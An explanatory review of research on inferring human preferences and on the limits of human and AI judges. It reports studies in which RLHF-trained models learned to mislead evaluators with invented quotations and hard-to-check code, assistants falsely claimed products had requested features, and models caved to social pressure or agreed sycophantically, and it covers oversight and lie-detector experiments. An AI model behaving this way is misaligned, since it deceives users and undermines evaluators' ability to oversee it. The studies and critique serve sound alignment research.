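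Even a small difference in program length can matter. Under the usual way of turning length into probability, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the cake hater is about a thousand times less likely than the cake lover. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and the same preference for short programs would probably favour the cake lover over the weak-willed fruit lover by a much larger margin, because the program for the fruit lover has to specify the weakness. If the person really does want fruit, this method would then give a high probability to the wrong account.

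The practical risk is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, there is some reward function compatible with that person's behaviour under which the machine's shortfall in reward is at least half the largest possible.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and connect them to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise. A model would need such assumptions too, and might well learn them from human writing, where people often explain one another's behaviour. But it would then be relying on human opinion about what counts as a mistake.

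Looking inside a person's brain could add information that their behaviour doesn't contain. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he holds the one hand that beats hers. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell which explanation is right by checking whether it calls when her chance of winning is above or below one half. But the observer would first have to know which part of her brain represents that chance, which also requires interpretation.

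### Assuming facts about human error, or learning them

The theorem rules out inference with no assumptions, so the practical question is how much a modest set of assumptions can achieve. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) specifies two kinds of error in advance. A person may have false beliefs, and she may discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. If k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. When the same choice is 30 days away, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but once the 30 days have passed she takes the $100 instead.

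Their program analyzes a person's route through a small town with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. It tries many combinations of goals, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how well each explains the route. A walker who sets off for the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way probably values the café more but didn't foresee the temptation. One who takes a longer route to avoid the shop probably did foresee it.

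In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two outings and took the longer route to the café on the third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, 54% (±7 points) said she preferred the café, which is also consistent with an even split. Another experiment gives better evidence that people reason this way. After seeing the walker choose the café twice, 120 people rated temptation, either given in to or avoided, as the best explanation for what she did next.

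These experiments show that the program's assumptions resemble people's, but they can't show that the inferences are right, because the walker was invented and human opinion was the standard. Evans and colleagues say that finding a different standard is a priority.

The method also depends on listing the right errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A system whose only listed error was impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

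They therefore tried to learn the planner from data. Both of their methods still assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that her goals are known for some of the tasks, and the other assumes that her planning is close to optimal. They tested the methods on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards and penalties on seven squares. Some were short-sighted, some over- or underconfident, and some impatient. Half of them also chose partly at random.

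The score was the share of the available reward that an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals. Assuming perfect rationality gave 67% on average, and assuming rationality with random noise gave 80%. The learned planners gave about 85% to 90%, but they lost some accuracy because a neural network only approximates planning. When the simulated person was rational, an exact calculation that assumed so recovered 98%, against about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. Their averages favor learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact calculation fell below 10% for some of the noisy simulated people and averaged 72% overall. They suggest combining learned planners with what psychologists already know about bias. The experiments used only simulated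 people, so how far the results apply to real people is unknown.

People's errors can even help an observer who knows about them infer what they value. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a walker separated from two rewards by a dangerous hole. A rational walker stays away whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from her choice which she values more, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers.

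### Predicting people's choices

Shah and colleagues found that a model can predict a person's moves well without correctly inferring the person's goals. They ran a version of their method without the assumption that people plan nearly optimally. It predicted a rational person's moves on new grids 72% of the time, better than any other method (the next best managed 64%), but recovered only about 3% of the available reward. The network had found a combination of goals and planner that reproduced the moves, but those goals were almost useless for earning reward.

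Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to predict human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychological experiments as plain text, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it. During training, they scored the model only on its predictions of participants' responses, not on the rest of the text.

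On participants it had not seen, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice a person actually made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also did well when they changed the story, turning a game about spaceships into one about magic carpets. In *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, an article in The New York Times, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved, called Centaur the first model to do all these types of task the way a human subject does.

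The test closest to everyday reasoning used logic problems based on the American law school entrance exam, a kind of task the researchers had kept out of the training data. Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92, which means Centaur assigned a probability of about 19% to the answer a person gave, compared with about 15% for Llama. Centaur had therefore learned something general about how people answer, but it was far from able to predict which mistake a particular person would make.

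Several psychologists dispute that Centaur models human thought at all. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions, which explained what the participant was trying to do. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions were to answer "J" every time, even though a system that followed instructions would have answered "J". Given only the participant's earlier choices, it beat them on two. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had already found that Centaur kept most of its advantage after they removed crucial information from the instructions.

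Centaur predicted better with the full text, so it wasn't ignoring the task. Using a person's earlier choices is also a legitimate way to predict later ones, since people who repeat themselves are easier to predict. But relying on earlier choices matters for evaluating reasoning, because without the instructions nobody can tell whether pressing J was a mistake. Centaur's predictions remained good without them, so much of its accuracy must come from something other than comparing the person's choice with what the task required.

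*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Binz and colleagues didn't test Centaur severely enough, and that simple changes to an experiment make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. These critics care about explaining the mind, which an evaluator of reasoning doesn't need to do. A model could judge an argument well by methods quite unlike a human's. But it would need a standard of correctness, and Centaur's training didn't include one, because it raised the probability of whatever people answered, right or wrong.

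In an earlier study, for example, people had to predict the moves of either humans or an artificial player in simple economic games, and they were better at predicting humans. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for humans and 35% for the artificial player. Binz and colleagues count this in Centaur's favour, and it is a success at imitating people. But Centaur would have the same weakness as people if it were used to judge their predictions.

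Prediction can still help a model that has some other way to find the right answer. If it expects most shoppers to take the free phone and also works out that the deal costs $180 more, it can flag the choice as a likely mistake and perhaps explain why people make it. The model recognizes the mistake by doing the arithmetic, though, and the prediction only helps it choose what to check.

### Whether human judgements set a ceiling

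A model trained only on human judgements can judge better than the people who made them if those people make different mistakes. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be right 78.4% of the time, because all three raters are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five raters, the model would be right 84% of the time, and with 25 it would be right 98% of the time.

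The model doesn't need several labels for each question, because random mistakes also largely cancel across many similar questions, as in the *Beyond Binary Preferences* test with scrambled labels. A model may also have learned a good deal from its earlier training on text, and weak-to-strong experiments test whether training on flawed labels can bring that knowledge out.

Majority voting helps less when raters share mistakes. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 10% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is still 70%. A majority of three is now right 75.7% of the time, and adding raters can't raise that above 80%, because more votes don't help on the misleading questions. If all the raters always made the same mistakes, any number of them would be right 70% of the time.

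So the ceiling argument holds in one case, when the raters share the same errors and their votes are the only evidence. To find the misleading questions, a model would need some standard that doesn't depend on what the raters think.

Logic is the strongest such standard. For example, someone might argue that all nurses are hospital workers and some hospital workers are women, so some nurses are women. The conclusion is true, and a hurried rater may well approve. But the same form of argument would also lead to the conclusion that some dogs are cats, because all dogs are animals and some animals are cats. One counterexample shows that the reasoning is invalid, however many people accepted it, and anyone can check the counterexample once a model has found it. The same holds for arithmetic and for the formal proofs that Lean checks. However, a valid argument can still have false premises, and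 most human arguments leave premises out, so a critic must first decide what the person meant.

Checking for coherence works in more cases but proves less. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain has made a mistake, since the two must add up to 100%. If she paid 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, she would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A model can detect this mistake without knowing anything about the weather, but it can't tell which of the two numbers is wrong, and a person whose beliefs are coherent can still be wrong about everything.

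People disagree even about what makes preferences coherent. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many choose the certain million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. This combination violates the standard theory of rational choice, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Armstrong and Mindermann recount that when Slovic and Tversky asked people in 1974 which answers were rational, the respondents disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A model that marked the common answer as an error would therefore be relying on a disputed standard.

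The remaining way to judge reasoning is by its outcomes. The Go program AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from winning and losing, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. It could surpass humans without any human judging its moves correctly. Forecasts, engineering designs and medical treatments also have outcomes, though these are slower and noisier. Good reasoning can end badly by chance, and someone who guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no questions will get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. A model therefore needs many outcomes to learn which habits of reasoning work, but some of the most important decisions will only ever produce one.

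A model could therefore, in principle, recognise bad human reasoning where one of these standards applies, even if every rater makes the same mistake. It is less clear whether the model would report the mistake, since training on those raters' approval rewards it for agreeing with them.

### Who decides what people value

Questions about what people value are the hardest case, because they seem to have no answer beyond people's opinions. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) propose combining human and AI judgements to supervise advanced AI systems. They expect people to remain necessary partly because people are, by definition, more accurate than AI on questions of human values.

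A commenter disagreed, arguing that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes reject their own earlier answer when asked to reflect on it. They might also endorse some non-human process over their own judgement. Their answers therefore need interpretation before anyone can act on them.

Sophie Bridgers replied for the authors that people can certainly be wrong about their values under time pressure or with poor incentives. She said the claim was that people are by definition the *source* of information about human values, so an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions isn't in line with those values. She suggested improving the conditions. Carefully chosen people could deliberate over a series of questions, an AI could turn their answers into a draft constitution, and the people could then criticise the draft. The AI could point out where their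 criticisms contradict their earlier answers.

The commenter accepted the point about the source but thought the plan was doomed. He argued that people aren't consistent even in neutral settings, and that their conclusions can depend on what they happened to read or how someone framed the argument. Some may also consider snap judgements an important part of being human. He wanted a model to learn a notion of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. He added that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough model could accurately predict its verdict and use the prediction as feedback, without the committee having to meet. He thought this would also be safer, because a real committee can be manipulated.

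Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate or that the model had learned values robustly. Finding out would require some human input. Values also change, and a system might behave differently once in use. She agreed that people could do less if tests showed that the predictions were good.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, and both plans need the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. To learn values that are robust to inconsistency, a model needs a rule for which of a person's conflicting answers to discount. Bridgers needs a rule for which conditions count as best. Predicting a committee still requires that choice, since someone has to decide who sits on it, what they read and how long they talk.

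The choice affects how much control people keep. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. It would lock up the cake, for example, which would be seriously wrong unless she really does prefer fruit and eats cake only because her will is weak. Bridgers similarly warns against paternalistic AI that assumes it knows best and ignores human disagreement.

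The commenter is only partly right about manipulation. Nobody can bribe or threaten a predicted committee. But if a persuasive and misleading proposal would fool the real members into approving it, an accurately predicted committee will approve it too.

Bridgers's question about accuracy is the harder one for him to answer. If researchers compared the predictions with 100 real meetings and found no disagreement, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 3%, and the rate for unfamiliar proposals could be much higher. A system that searched thousands of proposals for one its predicted committee would approve could exploit errors in the prediction, just as a policy can exploit errors in a reward model. The real committee would still have to meet, especially to check proposals selected by such a search.

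## Experiments on people's ratings and on training from them

The mathematical results assumed that a rater has a preference, perhaps a biased one, and that her vote records it. Experiments can test that assumption, and they can also test whether a model trained on flawed ratings gets better at the task or only at winning approval.

### How firmly raters hold their preferences

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained in detail why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether choice blindness also happens when people rate AI answers.

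Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a new page then asked for a written reason for the choice. Six of these pages showed the chosen answer, and the other four showed the rejected answer under a heading that described it as the participant's choice.

Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unreported, and 39 of the 50 people reported none of their four. One participant had preferred an explanation that connects Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

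The 91% covers several different reactions. Language models sorted the written reasons, with manual checks. In 42 cases (21%), the reason matched the swapped-in answer, as in the Lucifer example, so participants were clearly defending an answer they had rejected. In 69 cases, the reason matched the participant's original choice, though some participants may have remembered their reason and typed it without rereading the page. In the other 71, the reason was too vague to match either answer. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants apparently noticed but didn't report it at the time.

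Fifty people are too few to show which kinds of raters notice swaps, but enough to show that most swaps went unnoticed. The published interval of 86% to 94% treats each person's four swaps as independent, so it is probably slightly too narrow, but a wider interval would still support that result.

It is harder to say whether the set-up is a fair test of real annotation. Wu's participants made their choice before the swap, and a real platform would have stored that original choice, so the study doesn't show that 91% of labels, or any other particular share, are wrong. The study also hid the other answer while participants wrote their reasons. Professional tools often keep both answers on screen, and Wu accepts that this difference limits how directly the result applies. The study does show that a fluent reason is weak evidence that the rater had that reason when choosing, which matters to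 developers who collect explanations to check that raters are paying attention.

Researchers could measure stability directly by showing people the same pair twice, some days apart, which Wu lists as future work. The closest figure in the study is participants' agreement rate of only 56.1% with the existing labels in the data, a public collection from Anthropic. If every rater had the same chance of picking the more popular answer in each pair, this rate would imply a chance of about 67%. The same calculation gives about 84% for OpenAI's raters, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Many of Wu's pairs were probably near ties, and people may more easily lose track of a choice that hardly mattered to them.

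### Model judges under the same test

If people accept false reports of their own choices this easily, a developer might prefer to use models as judges. Wu had fifteen language models judge 200 pairs each, then sent a follow-up message calmly stating that they had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

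The comparison with people is uneven because the model's first reply stayed in the conversation, so the model only had to look back at it. Wu also ran a version in which that reply contained only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance of false attributions then rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly all of them.

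Social pressure worked much better than misattribution. The social-pressure message stated the model's choice correctly but added that the experimenter thought the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave way 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models because a coding error mixed the two kinds of message for the other two.

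Giving way isn't always a mistake, because these pairs have no ground truth, many were close, and a colleague's disagreement is some reason to think again. But the message contained no argument, so a rate above 90% suggests that most of the models were complying rather than reconsidering. A model that complies like this could be useless for grading a conversation in which the user has already stated an opinion. Many of the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were small or are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe the graders that developers use today.

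### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu next trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the Anthropic collection, after swapping a known share of the labels at random. The smaller model (86 million parameters) lost 0.9 points of accuracy on new pairs with 10% of the labels swapped, and 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gap halved at 32.6%.

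Wu describes this as halving the signal while barely changing the result of the usual accuracy check. But random errors should shrink the differences between scores without reversing them. For example, if one answer is 3 points ahead, raters choose it 95% of the time. Swapping 16.3% of the labels lowers that to about 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4 points. Smaller gaps weaken training under a fixed KL penalty, but the developer can compensate by reducing the penalty.

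Errors concentrated on close pairs did more harm. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of the test pairs, nearly as many as when every label was random (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps reversed 23%. Wu argues that raters are also most easily misled on close pairs. However, a rater who can't decide is more likely to pick at random, and get about half of the close pairs wrong, than to get them all wrong. The test therefore resembles a shared bias on hard questions more than forgetfulness.

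Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection from 64 answers, and scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with the model trained on uncorrupted labels raised that score by 0.335. Selecting with the model trained on random labels didn't raise it, although that model's own scores kept rising as N grew.

### Training on approval

Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in comparison data, and the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues implies that this preference can grow under training. But a pattern in past comparisons doesn't show how a trained model will affect new raters. Sharma and colleagues did test human judges, though with a model they had explicitly told to deceive.

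*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to mislead people without being told to. In the first of two tasks, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had established the right answer. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

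For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) separately against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they used DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, but did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

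People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each answer. For reading, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per question and could run the program on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

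| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate in any of the three settings. In one reading setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They had started not far above it, which is unsurprising because 5,000 tokens take about 15 minutes to read.

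Several checks suggest that training caused the change. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading settings and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people don't explain the averages. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't seem to explain their errors. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of the imperfect reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

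### How the trained models misled people

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the inventions were more convincing after training. Before training, they were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. For a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also picked out real passages that favoured its answer, and its arguments were more consistent. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which made the mistake easier to notice.

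The trained models' programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic wrote three to five tests instead, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, against 58.3% for the earlier program, but only the earlier program failed the evaluators' tests. Trained models also made fewer of the errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

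A model can mislead people in this way without planning to, and the effect on them is the same as if it had planned to. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will tend to write programs that pass easy tests, and people who check those programs with easy tests will approve them.

### Was the reading experiment realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, set out to extend the study and found serious problems in its code. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Using GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, they estimated that the shortened text was insufficient to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples. The reward models received no passage at all. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

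They then repeated the training against a general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the whole passage. They used a newer policy, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because Llama 2 can't take in so much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. On this evidence, we can infer little from the reading result about what happens when a developer gives both models the information they need.

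The re-run doesn't quite establish what Chandna and colleagues claim. They attribute the original failure, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped, entirely to the missing text. But when they cut the text again and kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling, so the model or the prompts must have mattered too. Rising reward with flat accuracy is also close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported. Because the re-run had no human evaluators, it is unknown whether those answers would have fooled anyone. The re-run also covered only one of the three settings.

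The programming result holds up better. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. With only ten evaluators, the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.049), so a larger replication of this part of the study would be especially useful.

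Wen and colleagues replied that they had built in the flaws on purpose to imitate weak supervision, and had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that raters in a hurry can't check a long article either. But their paper hadn't mentioned the truncation or the missing passages. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, objected that later papers had cited the study as an example of misleading behaviour under natural conditions.

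The point about hurried raters is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify the design. The evaluators could search the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The main worry about capable systems is that a model may know the answer when the rater can't check it. Neither training set-up gave the full story only to the policy. The policy and the reward model both lacked it in the original training, and both had it in the corrected training.

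### An assistant that knows more than its judge

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case of this kind with a simulated online shop. The assistant had a table of features for three products, while the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three had it. The paper calls the training RLHF, but the feedback came from a model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations.

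The researchers trained one assistant on choices that the simulated customer made right after the conversation. They trained another on choices made in hindsight, after the customer had either bought something or decided not to, and had received some information about the result. They then tested both assistants, each based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 200 real people.

Right after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, satisfaction with the first assistant fell to 2.65, while satisfaction with the second barely changed, at 3.71. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers wanted to return the product, and 64% of the first assistant's buyers did, compared with 23% of the second's. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase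 scores −1 and no purchase scores 0, the first assistant's customers averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing.

The human test used only ten shopping scenarios and pre-generated replies, but it gives the clearest evidence here of what goes wrong when people rate too early. Their immediate ratings gave a developer no reason to choose the better assistant. Ratings made after people learned the outcome did, though few outcomes can be checked as quickly as a television's resolution.

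In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what assistants learned to say when trained on immediate feedback in this shop. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In the main tests, models rather than people evaluated the replies. One model recorded whether each reply claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted.

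When the table listed the feature as absent, the rate at which the Llama 3 assistant claimed it was present rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When the table left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. In one example, a customer asked for a microwave with a quick-start button. Before training, the assistant said the cheapest model's listing was unclear about whether it had one. After training, it said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

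Liang and colleagues also asked the assistant, in a multiple-choice format, whether each product had the feature. They conclude that training had mostly made what the assistant said depend less on what it believed, and had not confused it about the facts. They acknowledge that the probability a model gives to a multiple-choice answer is an imperfect measure of belief.

In a second set of results, OpenAI's o3-mini checked for four misleading styles of language. One was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop where the assistant had trained, but by only 7.9% on a broader set of scenarios.

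Human participants checked only these style labels. In the first check, 1,200 participants labelled a sample of replies themselves, and they agreed with one another barely more than chance. o3-mini matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the style. Another 300 participants read o3-mini's verdicts and reasoning before judging them, and mostly agreed. This is weaker support because the reasoning may have persuaded them. The results on product features deserve much more confidence, because anyone can check a claim about a button against the table.

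### Larger and newer models

These training experiments compare the same model before and after a known change, so they can show that a flawed reward causes misleading behaviour, but not how often this happens in current products. The trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had limited time, and the rewards included no independent check on the truth. Current products use larger models and a mix of training signals, and each of these differences could make the effect larger or smaller. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval has produced misleading behaviour in real products. They doubt only that the reading experiment shows how strongly ordinary training on paid raters' judgements produces such behaviour.

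Comparisons of released models show that later training can increase or reduce sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which share a 70-billion-parameter base model and differ only in the training Meta did afterwards. Llama 3.3 agreed with users' false statements about a tenth as often. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold from Mistral-7B to Zephyr-7B, which developers made by training Mistral-7B with DPO. Neither comparison isolates the effect of human ratings. The internal mechanisms associated with sycophancy changed little in both pairs, so much of the underlying tendency may remain even when agreement falls sharply.

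Training may also affect a model's persuasiveness more than size does. The Decoder describes a study of models trying to change people's opinions. Ten times more computing power added 1.59 percentage points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o with different later training differed by 3.5 points. The models had instructions to persuade, so the study doesn't show that training on people's approval makes models more persuasive without such instructions.

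*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports an encouraging result from much larger models, of 1 to 405 billion parameters, trained with a lie detector. With a detector that flagged 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trends were noisier with weaker detectors. Good detectors may be hard to get for the behaviour that approval training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own trained model.

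## Experiments that give people AI help in judging

Training on approval rewards misleading answers only when raters accept them, so one remedy is to make raters harder to fool. A model could help by answering their questions, pointing out flaws or looking up evidence. But this model may have the same blind spots as the model under review, and often the two are the same model. Experiments test this kind of help by comparing how well people judge with and without it.

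### The sandwiching design

Anthropic studied scalable oversight using a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability falls between that of the non-experts who question it and that of the experts who mark the results.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. In the full design, they may retrain the model as well as question it, and they stop when they are convinced that it is reliable. Medical experts then check whether it is. Researchers can repeat this until they have a method that works on the first attempt, which people will need once no expert can check the result.

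Anthropic simplified the design in its 2022 trial. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two existing tests replaced the experts. One test, MMLU, draws on school, university and professional exams. The other asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question.

| | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
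| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants developed their own ways of questioning the model. Some asked for individual facts before asking for an answer. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions to see whether the model contradicted itself.

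These averages come from only four people per task. Anthropic hired five for each task, then excluded one from each group who had beaten the model without help. The design requires non-experts, but excluding these people also removed those the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors wouldn't. This probably didn't matter much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

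More worryingly, the participants' confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, so people who had been slightly underconfident became overconfident. When the four participants' combined vote had the highest confidence the scoring allowed (99%), it was right 81% of the time.

### Whether participants were checking the model

A person working with a model can score higher than either would alone without ever catching the model in a mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from Anthropic's trial. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered by themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

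A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. With four options per question, people who know 43% of the answers and guess the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did without help. They would reach 75.4% by keeping the answers they knew and copying the model on the other questions, if the model was right on 57% of those. This is plausible, because the model scored 57.2% on the exam questions when simply asked for the answer.

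The message counts are weaker evidence than they look, because hard questions probably lead to long conversations whether or not questioning the model helps. The strategy also can't explain the reading results. Nobody knew the answers before seeing the story, and message counts there had no clear relation to accuracy, yet the gain over the model was about as large. Participants checked the model by asking it for quotations and looking them up in the text, which was easy because the text was on the screen.

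The distinction matters because answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest stops working as models improve. A person helps only on questions that she can answer and the model can't, and there are fewer of these as models get better.

A fair test of AI help should therefore compare it with always believing the model. Many experiments have compared it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The researchers assign the model the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%, which is easy to beat. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always believes it scores as well as the model does. In *Confirmation bias*, the longer version of the same paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) trace the term "open consultancy" to Roger (2024),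 whose version also trains the model to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues left that training out, which made open consultancy easier to beat.

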